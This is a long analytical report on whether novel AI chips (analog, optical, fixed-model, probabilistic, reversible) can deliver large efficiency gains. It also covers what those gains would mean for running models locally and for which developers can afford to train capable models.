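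The sum is an analog signal, though, and the rest of the computer is digital, so each column needs a converter to turn its signal into a number. The inputs need converters too. Suppose a column has 256 cells and its converter uses 1 picojoule per reading. That adds about 4 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) to each multiply-accumulate. If noise limits the converter, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as much energy, so two more bits would raise the added energy to about 62 femtojoules. Longer columns spread the converter's energy use over more cells, but they also produce sums that need more precision. The exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers takes up to 24 bits, and an 8-bit converter discards most of them.

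Analog chips therefore give up precision, and their cells also drift and differ slightly from one another. The chips work best with fixed parameters, but language models also multiply newly computed numbers by each other in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. An analog chip would have to rewrite its cells constantly to do these multiplications, or leave them to digital circuits.

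Mamaluy and colleagues discuss a cell with two transistors and one capacitor, which replaces the thousands of switching events in a digital multiply-accumulate with a few charge transfers. They put the energy use of such schemes at 1 to 100 femtojoules, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times below current systems. But they are comparing the energy of a device with that of a complete machine, even though they argue in the same article that a full accounting has to start at the wall plug. Their figure, like EnCharge's for its own analog chip, does not establish how much energy a complete system would save on a large language model.

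Optical computing has a similar conversion problem. An optical chip represents numbers by the brightness or phase of light. A component that dims a beam by a set fraction performs a multiplication, and a detector that collects several beams adds them. The light loses little energy on the way, but the chip uses energy to convert each input into light and each result back into a digital signal, and its lasers need power too. Optical components must also be roughly as large as the wavelength of the light, around a micrometer, while the H100's transistors sit about 0.1 micrometers apart. An optical processor therefore fits far fewer multipliers into the same area.

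Optical arithmetic also leaves most of the parameters in electronic memory. Where arithmetic uses 30% of a system's energy, optical arithmetic could improve the system's efficiency at most 1.43-fold, even if it used no energy itself. Optical links between chips look more promising because they are meant to reduce the 1 to 10 picojoules used to send each bit off a chip by wire.

### Chips with one model built in

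A chip that holds a model permanently in its circuits never has to read the parameters from outside memory. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) describes one such chip, the HC1 from the start-up Taalas, which has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B etched into its silicon. The HC1 produced 16,960 tokens per second at about 200 watts, roughly 48 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs. AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas.

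These figures come to 0.012 joules per token. The saving depends on how busy the competing GPU is. An H100 serving one user must read all 16 billion bytes of the model (at 16 bits per parameter) for each token, which takes about 3.3 joules at its rated power and bandwidth. In that case, the Taalas chip is nearly 300 times as efficient. With a large batch of users, arithmetic becomes the H100's main constraint. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, the H100 would use about 0.028 joules per token, which shrinks the Taalas chip's advantage to little more than twofold. At 8 bits, the advantage almost disappears. The HC1's clearest benefit is therefore speed, along with efficiency when only a few people use the model.

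The owner cannot replace the chip's model, even though leading developers release new ones every few months. Small add-on adjustments are possible, but anything larger requires a new chip, according to Nexithon Technologies. Large models would also need many chips. At the same density, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters would fill about 84, and most of that silicon would sit idle at any moment because the model uses only a few of its experts for each token. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* also proposes a chip with a fixed model, but as a design rather than a tested product.

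A fixed-model chip makes most sense for a small model that its owner expects to run unchanged for years, for example in a household device.

### Euclyd's 100-fold claim

The Dutch start-up Euclyd says it can achieve a 100-fold gain with a digital chip that remains programmable. Its design puts 16,384 small processors next to a terabyte of fast memory in each package. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) reports that the company's first test chip has run a complete language model in the laboratory and uses 4.1 picojoules per multiply-accumulate. Samsung made the test chip with an older, 8-nanometer process, and Euclyd expects a 2-nanometer version to use less than 1 picojoule.

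The 4.1 picojoules comes from working silicon, but it does not support the claim of a 100-fold gain. The H100's rating works out at 1.4 picojoules per multiply-accumulate at 16 bits. The article says the first chip demonstrated the 100-fold gain, but eeNews Europe attributes it to modeled performance on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The figure is for a planned rack of 32 packages. IO+'s earlier *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem* called the numbers a projection that the company had not validated at commercial scale. Full production is due in 2028.

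Euclyd's planned rack would perform 1.024 quintillion 4-bit operations per second on 125 kilowatts, or 8.2 trillion per joule. In Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site, 40,000 Rubin GPUs would perform 14 trillion per joule, counting all the power the site uses. Euclyd's advantage would therefore have to come entirely from keeping its processors supplied with data. To produce 100 times as many tokens per joule as the Rubin site on the same model, Euclyd's rack would have to run near its peak while the Rubin chips ran at about 0.6% of theirs. GPUs do run that inefficiently when they serve one or two users at a time, but not when an operator fills them with work, so a 100-fold gain is not plausible as an average for a busy data center.

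By comparison, OpenAI's Jalapeño, also a specialized digital chip, produces less than twice as many tokens per joule as Nvidia's Blackwell racks at peak throughput. Another start-up, Tensordyne, hopes to save energy by storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

Circuits that add are smaller and use less energy than those that multiply. XPU.pub's *Tensordyne Napier* explains that the space saved leaves room for 256 megabytes of memory on the chip, so it uses slower external memory less often. Ordinary addition becomes harder, however, because the logarithm of a sum has no equally simple rule, and the chip has to approximate it or convert the numbers back.

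### Probabilistic hardware

Probabilistic chips use thermal noise to generate random numbers instead of spending energy to suppress it. Their basic element is the p-bit, which flips randomly between −1 and 1. Its neighbors influence the odds, through connections whose strengths the user sets:

probability of 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(h + ΣJs)))

In this formula, h is the p-bit's own bias, s is the state of each neighbor and J is the strength of the connection to it. As the chip repeatedly updates its p-bits, the patterns it settles into follow a probability distribution that the connections define. This is useful for problems that require random samples, including some kinds of generative AI.

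Extropic, a company in San Francisco, has finished designing a chip called Z1 with 269,568 p-bits and a power draw of less than one watt. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) promises early access in 2027 and up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs "for the right workloads". The company has shipped desktop machines built around a much smaller chip, but its large efficiency figures come from simulations. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026), by Extropic's researchers, shows how to translate general random processes into p-bit programs. The researchers tested the method only in software, on examples such as a random walk and a model of financial markets.

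Updating all of Z1's p-bits once takes an estimated 3 × 10^-10 joules, or about 1.2 femtojoules each. A single read or write, which moves data off or onto the chip, takes roughly 1,000 times as much energy as an update. A program that performed 100 updates for every read would spend more than 90% of its energy on reading. The chip therefore saves energy only on problems where it can run for a long time between reads.

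Language models don't suit Z1 well because each of its p-bits connects to just 16 others nearby, whereas the layers of a typical language model connect every input to every output. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes a family of sparse models adapted to the chip, with 4-bit parameters, four inputs per output and a modified form of attention. A conventional reprogrammable chip handles the operations that Z1 cannot. Extropic estimates a gain of more than 100-fold over GPUs, using the H100 as its reference. A developer would have to train new models of this kind, and the advantage would only be real if those models matched the quality of ordinary ones.

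The best measurements are for a different type of problem, annealing, which is a search for the lowest-energy arrangement of a large network. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) compares p-bit machines made from reprogrammable chips with a GPU whose power the researchers recorded during the test. One machine reached the target with less than 2% of the GPU's energy. The GPU used 3.6 to 5.1 times as much energy as the other machine, which had a million p-bits.

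Even this result depends on the GPU's software. The researchers' GPU program took 20 picoseconds per update, while specialized programs for a simpler version of the problem take 3 to 5. Where such a program could be used, it might eliminate most of the million-p-bit machine's advantage. But a purpose-built chip should beat the reprogrammable ones in the test, so the measurements do not show how efficient p-bits could become. Other companies are building related hardware. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, introduces one such chip, Normal Computing's CN101.

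### Reversible computing

Reversible computing is the only one of these approaches that could in principle get below Landauer's bound, because the bound applies to erasing information and a reversible circuit erases none. Such a circuit keeps enough information to run each step backward, and it recovers most of the energy in its signals instead of turning it into heat.

An ordinary circuit connects a wire abruptly to the supply voltage and loses ½CV² as heat, where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss is much smaller:

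heat ≈ (RC ÷ t) × CV²

R is the resistance of the path, and the formula holds when t is much longer than RC. When t is 100 times RC, the circuit loses a fiftieth as much heat as it would with ordinary switching. Each further doubling of t halves this loss, until leakage becomes the main loss. A resonant circuit, which works like an electrical pendulum, supplies the rising and falling voltage and takes the energy back.

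Frank and Edwards calculate that this could reduce the energy of a logic step from 240 attojoules at the end of the roadmap to about 0.1. That 2,400-fold gain would come from a factor of 6 for lower voltage multiplied by about 400 for energy recovery. The calculations use simplified models that leave out some forms of leakage and all the extra circuitry that reversible designs need, which, as Shankar notes, includes more transistors, communication and memory. Sandia completed the design of a small test chip in 2020, but the group had tested its resonant power supply only in simulation, with a simple load.

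The main sacrifice is speed. The 2,400-fold figure applies to a die running on 0.01 watts, where it does the work of a conventional die using 24 watts. Replacing 700 watts of conventional logic would take about 30 such dies, before counting the extra transistors. At the power levels of today's GPUs, the advantage is much smaller because the circuits have to switch faster and recover less of their energy. Frank and Edwards hope that manufacturers will stack many layers of low-power circuits in one package. Until that becomes cheap, the buyer of a reversible computer would save on electricity but spend more on silicon, already the larger expense.

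## Who can run capable models: the Intelligence per Watt study of local machines

More efficient chips could widen access to AI by letting people run capable models on machines they own. The Intelligence per Watt study, by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, tested how far this had come by late 2025. They ran more than 20 open-weight models on eight accelerators, including Apple's M4 Max, which comes in desktop computers, and Nvidia's B200. They counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token, so OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B qualified, a mixture-of-experts model with about 120 billion parameters in total.

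### How the study scored answers

The researchers drew half of their million queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and half from NaturalReasoning, a set of technical questions with reference answers. They also used two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

For the chat queries, a language model judge compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as a success. For NaturalReasoning, the judge checked each answer against the reference. The researchers name GPT-4o as the judge in their methods description, but Qwen3-235B in their limitations. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing other models' answers with its own.

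The study's measure divides accuracy by power:

intelligence per watt = share of queries answered successfully ÷ average power in watts

The table shows the best local model and machine of each year. The last column is the power that the other figures imply.

| Year | Model | Accelerator (memory) | Success rate | Accuracy per kilowatt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 (24 GB) | 23.2% | 0.79 | 293 W |
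| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada (48 GB) | 48.7% | 1.80 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max (128 GB) | 71.3% | 4.18 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. But the models' factor is just the rise in accuracy (71.3 ÷ 23.2), and the chips' factor is just the fall in power (293 ÷ 171).

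Some of the rise in accuracy came from hardware, because GPT-OSS-120B takes up about 60 GB with 4-bit parameters and neither of the earlier cards could have held it. The fall in power is uncertain. GPT-OSS-120B drew 268 watts on the M4 Max in a separate test on agent tasks, and the study's figures for smaller models imply about 350 watts on the same chip. At 268 watts, the chips' contribution would shrink from 1.7-fold to 1.1-fold, and the total gain would shrink to 3.4-fold.

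Accuracy per watt also leaves out how long an answer takes. Running the small model Qwen3-4B, an iPhone 16 Pro scored seven times as high per watt as the M4 Max. The phone drew 9.5 watts and the M4 Max 240, but the phone needed 37 seconds per query instead of 3.5, so its advantage per joule was only twofold. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, better models could multiply the 2025 score on these queries by at most 1.4. A 100-fold gain on this measure would have to come almost entirely from lower power.

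### What the 71.3% covers

The 71.3% appears to be a plain average of GPT-OSS-120B's results on the four sets: 88.9% on WildChat, 64.9% on NaturalReasoning, 80.4% on MMLU-Pro and 51.5% on SuperGPQA. It is often read as the share of queries on which a local model matches or beats a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but only the WildChat result compares the model with another one. The other three are shares of correct answers.

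Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that local models can handle 88.7% of queries. They count a query as handled if any of the 20-odd models answered it successfully, so to match that figure, a user would need to know in advance which model to ask.

The comparison model, Qwen3-235B, was already behind the frontier when the study was done. It scored 70.0% on NaturalReasoning, compared with 82.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and has since fallen further behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Epoch AI puts a July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B at 146, GPT-OSS-120B at 141, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, at 159.

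Most of the queries were single questions in English of at most 32,000 characters, or about 8,000 tokens, which is less than a tenth of the median coding-agent request in SemiAnalysis' newer benchmark. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran 245 agent tasks as a check. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5% of the terminal tasks on the M4 Max and 39.7% on a server with eight H100s. The desktop machine was therefore almost as accurate as the server, but it took about 11 times as long.

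On the hardest reasoning questions, the success rate rose only from 3.3% to 4.7% between 2023 and 2025. The study therefore supports the claim that by late 2025 a good desktop machine could handle most everyday chat and many textbook-style questions, which is narrower than its headline claim.

### Local machines use more energy for the same answer

Local inference is less efficient than data-center inference when both use the same model. With one query at a time, the B200 delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max. A data center would rarely process queries one at a time, and running 64 at once raised the B200's accuracy per joule another 11- to 20-fold.

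For GPT-OSS-120B, the two effects together make the busy B200 about 31 times as efficient as the Mac. An average answer uses about 17 kilojoules on the Mac and 0.5 on the B200. Someone working alone has few queries to run together, so this gap would remain even if both chips became 100 times more efficient.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless found large savings from using local machines alongside a data center. They simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, sending easy ones to small models on M4 Max machines and the rest to Qwen3-235B on Nvidia's H200. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59%. As they acknowledge, the saving comes mainly from using smaller models. An operator could run the same small models in a data center and probably save more. The cost figure is based on marketplace prices per token, so it excludes the price of the Macs.

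### How far local and open-weight models trail the frontier

A home user can run only open-weight models that fit in the machine's memory. Relying on open weights puts the user a few months behind the best available models, and the memory limit adds a longer delay.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming GPU, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from July 2025, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before. Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models for such tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

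Estimates for open-weight models of any size are more recent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each model took to reach an earlier frontier score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and related skills.

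| Comparison with the best closed models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on one gaming GPU | 6–12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |
| Best open-weight models, many tests | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Tasks that take people 8 to 12 hours | about 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
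| Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | Barry, October 2026 |

The lag is longer on private tests, which developers cannot easily train for, and on specialized skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photos of furniture assembly. The most favorable comparisons, which give three to four months, therefore probably understate the lag for many practical uses.

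A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla finds that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so the 4.4-month lag it reports means closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If models on a gaming GPU trail by 6 to 12 months on these tasks too, frontier models handle tasks 2 to 4.5 times as long. Faster progress at the frontier would widen that difference.

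Epoch AI has not updated its estimate for gaming GPUs in the past year, and small models have improved since. But the best open-weight models have become too large for these GPUs. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 80 times as many as the largest models in Epoch AI's comparison.

### A rack's work on a household circuit

Suppose that a current rack with 72 Blackwell chips draws 120 kilowatts, and that chips, memory and links all become 100 times more efficient:

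120 kilowatts ÷ 100 = 1.2 kilowatts

A standard American household circuit supplies 1.8 kilowatts (15 amps at 120 volts), or about 1.4 kilowatts continuously. The future machine could therefore do a rack's work from a wall socket. Running nonstop, it would use about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly doubling an average American home's electricity use.

The machine would still need the rack's memory. At 192 GB per chip, 72 chips hold 13.8 terabytes, and a gain in performance per watt does not reduce the number of bytes a model takes up. Prices for current desktop machines give a rough idea of the cost. Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026) lists a machine with 192 GB for $6,799, or $35.41 per gigabyte including the processor. At that rate, holding a model's parameters at 4 bits each would cost:

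| What the machine must hold | Memory | Cost at $35.41 per GB |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 27 billion parameters | 13.5 GB | $480 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 GB | $2,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 336 GB | $11,900 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 1,400 GB | $49,600 |
| Everything in the rack's memory | 13,800 GB | $490,000 |

These costs are too low for a fast machine, because the desktop uses slower and cheaper memory than the rack does. They also don't include the memory needed to hold the text of conversations.

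A household doesn't need a whole rack, which can serve thousands of people, but it does need one complete copy of any model it runs. Power is already a minor obstacle to running one at home. The 192 GB machine peaks at 198 watts. Eight of them could hold Kimi K3 and would draw just under 1.6 kilowatts at peak, within the limit of a single household circuit. They would cost about $54,000 and generate text slowly, since each token would pass through several machines.

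Apple's Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip offers up to 512 GB of memory, according to TWiT's *Local AI Revolution* (2026). That is enough for DeepSeek-R1 but about a third of what Kimi K3 needs. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits can fit a larger model into the same memory, with some loss of quality. In the Intelligence per Watt study, moving Qwen3-14B from 16 bits to 4 cut its energy use 3.2-fold and lowered its SuperGPQA score from 54.5% to 49.0%. The 4-bit version still scored slightly higher than the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, which takes up more memory. A buyer with limited memory therefore usually does better with a larger model stored in fewer bits. Most of that gain is already in use, so home machines will get much closer to the frontier only if memory becomes cheaper or small models improve.

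Prices for local AI hardware have been rising. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to data centers buying the same memory, and notes that prices for hosted models held steady or fell. At the end of November, a machine with 128 GB cost between $3,500 and $7,901 depending on the platform, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026). If the amount of memory a dollar buys instead grew 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for AI chips' performance per dollar, the $490,000 would take 11 to 12 years to fall to $4,900.

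Owning a machine costs even more per token when it is used little. In Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026), the fastest machine for one user costs $4,000 and produces 19.8 tokens per second with a model of 27 billion parameters. Running day and night for three years, it would generate about 1.9 billion tokens at a cost of $2.14 per million, excluding electricity. At two hours of use a day, the cost would be about $26 per million. Hosts charged $0.45 per million output tokens for the similarly sized Qwen3-32B in August 2025. Eliminating the electricity cost would barely change this comparison, and neither would a 100-fold gain in performance per watt.

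Some people will pay more to run a model locally for privacy or to use it without an internet connection. Others can rent the same open-weight model for far less than a suitable machine costs. Training a new model is a separate and much larger expense. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that local models run without a provider who could watch for misuse.

### Efficient hardware for firms' own premises

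Companies with their own server rooms stand to gain more from efficiency, because their power and cooling are limited and they have enough users to keep a machine busy. The Dutch chipmaker Axelera is targeting these customers. Stevens (2026) reports in *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware* that the company's new Titania design scales up to a 400-watt chip and a 6-kilowatt server. An ordinary company's air-cooled racks supply 20 to 30 kilowatts, so the server can fit beside existing equipment, whereas a GPU rack usually needs liquid cooling.

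Manuel Botija, Axelera's head of product, told theCUBE Research that companies are "locked out because of the cost and the power" of GPU racks. He also said Axelera's new server can perform like a data-center GPU, but this is a seller's claim with no benchmark result or price to support it. Axelera's earlier chip, Europa, began shipping only in September.

Botija's argument about power is sound, and a gain much smaller than 100-fold would be enough to solve that problem. A fivefold gain would reduce a 120-kilowatt rack to 24 kilowatts, which many existing server rooms could supply and cool. Cost is harder to solve with efficiency, because a company that could power a GPU rack would still have to buy it, and Botija put the price at $1 million or more.

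## Who can train capable models: the access effect and the performance effect

Training a model takes far more computing than running one. According to Ostrovsky, a frontier training run now takes around 10^26 operations, which would take a single H100 about 8,000 years at 40% of its peak speed. If computing became much cheaper, smaller organizations could train models that only the richest companies can train today. The richest companies could also train better models, so they might keep their lead.

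### More developers and better models

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Hardware turns money into operations, and an algorithm turns operations into performance, meaning a directly measured result such as accuracy on a test set:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h reflects how many operations a dollar buys, and f_a how well the training method uses them. Both improve over time. If each improvement multiplies a developer's effective compute, which is how researchers usually measure it, the model simplifies to:

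performance = f(investment × efficiency)

Suppose efficiency in this sense rises 100-fold. A model that used to cost $100 million to train now costs $1 million, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer who still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $10 billion, which they call the performance effect. Both effects follow from the same change, so a government or chipmaker cannot choose only one.

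Their main example is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. Most of the fall came from software. GPU performance per dollar doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period, while better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, a factor of 40. With better chips alone, training the classifier would still have cost about $250 in 2021.

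### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups of developers with large, moderate and small budgets, and a "Capability X" that a model gains once its performance passes some threshold. The developers with the largest budgets reach it first. If each group has 100 times the budget of the next and efficiency quadruples every year, the middle group reaches it 3.3 years after the first group, and the smallest 6.6 years after the first. By then the largest developers have more capable models.

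Dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design a biological weapon, will probably also appear first in large developers' models and spread to others later. Pilz and colleagues therefore want these developers to test their models for such capabilities and share the results, so that governments can prepare before the capabilities spread. The leaders' better models could also help with defense, for instance by finding vulnerabilities before attackers do. Using better models for defense works less well in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defense.

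Some dangerous models need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. A similar tool for designing pathogens might be within reach of a small laboratory from the start.

Several other circumstances could change how large the leaders' advantage is, or how much it matters:

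| Circumstance | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Performance reaches a ceiling | Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s | Others catch up |
| Returns to compute diminish quickly | Each doubling of compute helps less than the last | The lead narrows |
| The winner takes the market | A company builds its chatbot into a search engine people already use | The leader keeps its customers after losing its technical lead |
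| Developers compete head to head | Automated trading | Even a tiny lead pays well |
| Leaders invest more or keep methods private | Custom chips and unpublished algorithms | The lead widens |
| A developer publishes its model, or someone steals it | Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 | Others get the capability without training |

People can already use capable models considerably sooner than they could train them, because some developers publish their models' weights. In Epoch AI's comparison, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, trails closed models by only six to seven months, and anyone who downloads it needs only enough hardware to run it. When weights are published, the order in which developers could afford to train such a model is a poor guide to when an attacker can use one.

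The access effect is weaker when the largest developers keep efficiency gains for themselves, as OpenAI does with its Jalapeño chip.

### Whether the leaders' advantage shrinks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns are strong enough for cheaply trained models to catch up almost completely. They start from an empirical formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

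loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the number of training operations, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

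| Years after the start | Leader's spending on one model | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.19 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing. It shrinks because both developers are approaching the same floor, so the leader has less and less to gain. The timing is uncertain. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

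Most people care about what a model can do, though, and a small difference in loss could still matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three of the earlier paper's authors, qualifies the original claim. It proves that developers' results converge whenever the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly. If the measure has no limit, they converge only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

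Chess illustrates both cases. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a bigger computer. But larger chess engines can still beat smaller ones.

The length of task a model can complete has no obvious upper limit. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, it completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. For a success rate of 50%, the longest task is:

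n ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the task. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a 100-fold gain in efficiency would do slightly better than that. Take two developers, one with 10^23 operations and one with 10^26, and suppose that the smaller one's model can handle one-hour tasks. If error falls in proportion to the part of the loss above the floor, the gain changes their positions as follows:

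| | Smaller developer | Larger developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss above the floor, before | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Loss above the floor, after | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Length of task, before | 1 hour | 2.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Length of task, after | 2 hours | 6 hours | 3.9 hours |

The same 100-fold gain halves the larger developer's advantage in loss and doubles its advantage in task length. Whether the smaller developer has caught up depends on what its customers need. A company that wants routine emails answered would soon see no difference between the two developers' models, but a company that wants whole software projects completed would still see one.

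Fogelson and colleagues think much of the harm from dangerous capabilities may depend on whether a model reaches a fixed threshold, such as being able to reliably guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. In that case, small developers eventually reach that threshold, as Pilz and colleagues predicted. But other harms depend on a contest, for example between an attacker's model and a defender's, where a lead could remain valuable.

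Recent progress gives some reason to doubt that the loss formula predicts ability well. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, the formula implies that task length grows by about 50% a year. Mozilla estimates that task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, which is 4.5-fold growth a year. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, probably explains much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues had warned that their argument might not hold for models trained this way, because such models can go beyond imitating human text. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also reports faster progress since developers introduced reasoning models in September 2024. The best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

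There is little direct evidence on small developers. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that their MMLU-Pro scores had become much closer. This supports convergence for people who buy access to models. For training, they had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for compute. The performance gap between small and large models looked constant or growing, but they called these data inconclusive. Their formula predicts that the gap will peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters, so it is too early to tell whether they were right.

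The lag of a few months between open-weight and closed models is also inconclusive. Moonshot and Z.ai have large budgets, and they can learn from what the leaders have tried. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments and abandoned ideas. A competitor who knows which ideas worked can skip much of that work, so catching up can be much cheaper than leading.

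### Energy is a small part of the cost of training

Pilz and colleagues model hardware efficiency as operations per dollar. The targets for AI chips are set in operations per joule, which affect a developer's costs mainly through the electricity bill.

Energy is a small share of the total cost of training. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues built the most detailed public model of training costs for Epoch AI in 2024. *Cost Stack*, an online guide, gives the breakdown as 21–30% for chips, 22–30% for servers and networking, 29–49% for staff and 2–6% for energy. If staff costs are excluded, energy could account for up to about 12%. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses $3,000 of electricity over its life and costs $30,000 to buy, which makes electricity 9% of the combined cost.

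If performance per watt rises 100-fold and the price of hardware per operation stays the same, the saving is:

saving = energy's share × (1 − 1/100)

| Energy's share of the cost | Cost of a $100 million training run afterward | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $98.0 million | 2.0% |
| 6% | $94.1 million | 5.9% |
| 10% | $90.1 million | 9.9% |

Even free electricity would save only another $0.1 million in the last case. The table leaves out savings on buildings. More efficient chips need fewer electrical transformers and less cooling, and if this equipment made up another 10% of the cost and its cost fell in proportion, the total saving would be just under 20%. That is still far less than the 99% that a 100-fold gain in performance per dollar would save.

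That larger saving is coming, but slowly. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measures for AI chips since 2023, in constant dollars, a 100-fold gain would take:

ln 100 ÷ ln 1.49 ≈ 11.5 years

Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer with a thousandth of a leader's budget would need about 17 years of hardware progress at this rate to afford the leader's current training run, or about 5 years if algorithms also improved 2.8-fold a year.

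Competition can lower prices without any improvement in efficiency. *Cost Stack* gives the rental price of an H100 as $8 an hour in early 2024 and about $1.50 in late 2025. It calls this a drop of 60–70%, although the two prices imply 81%. Either way, the price of using the same chip fell by more than half in under two years, which helped small developers far more than eliminating its electricity use would have.

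Meanwhile, the leaders' spending has grown faster than prices have fallen. Epoch AI finds that frontier training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Combined with a 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, that implies 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, which matches the fivefold growth Epoch measures directly. Cottier and colleagues earlier found that costs had grown more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A developer with a fixed budget gains 1.49-fold a year from hardware, so its compute falls behind the leaders' by a factor of more than three each year.

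### When power is the limit

Performance per watt matters much more to a developer who has money for more chips but no electricity to run them. Suppose one developer has a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes according to Epoch AI, and another has a megawatt. With H100s at 40% of their peak in a typical facility, each joule yields about 0.23 trillion operations. In 90 days they could perform:

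| Power supply | Operations now | Operations after a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 1 gigawatt | 1.8 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^29 |

The smaller laboratory could then match the size of a current frontier training run, which is the access effect. The larger developer would also have 100 times as much compute as before, and would still have 1,000 times as much as the smaller laboratory.

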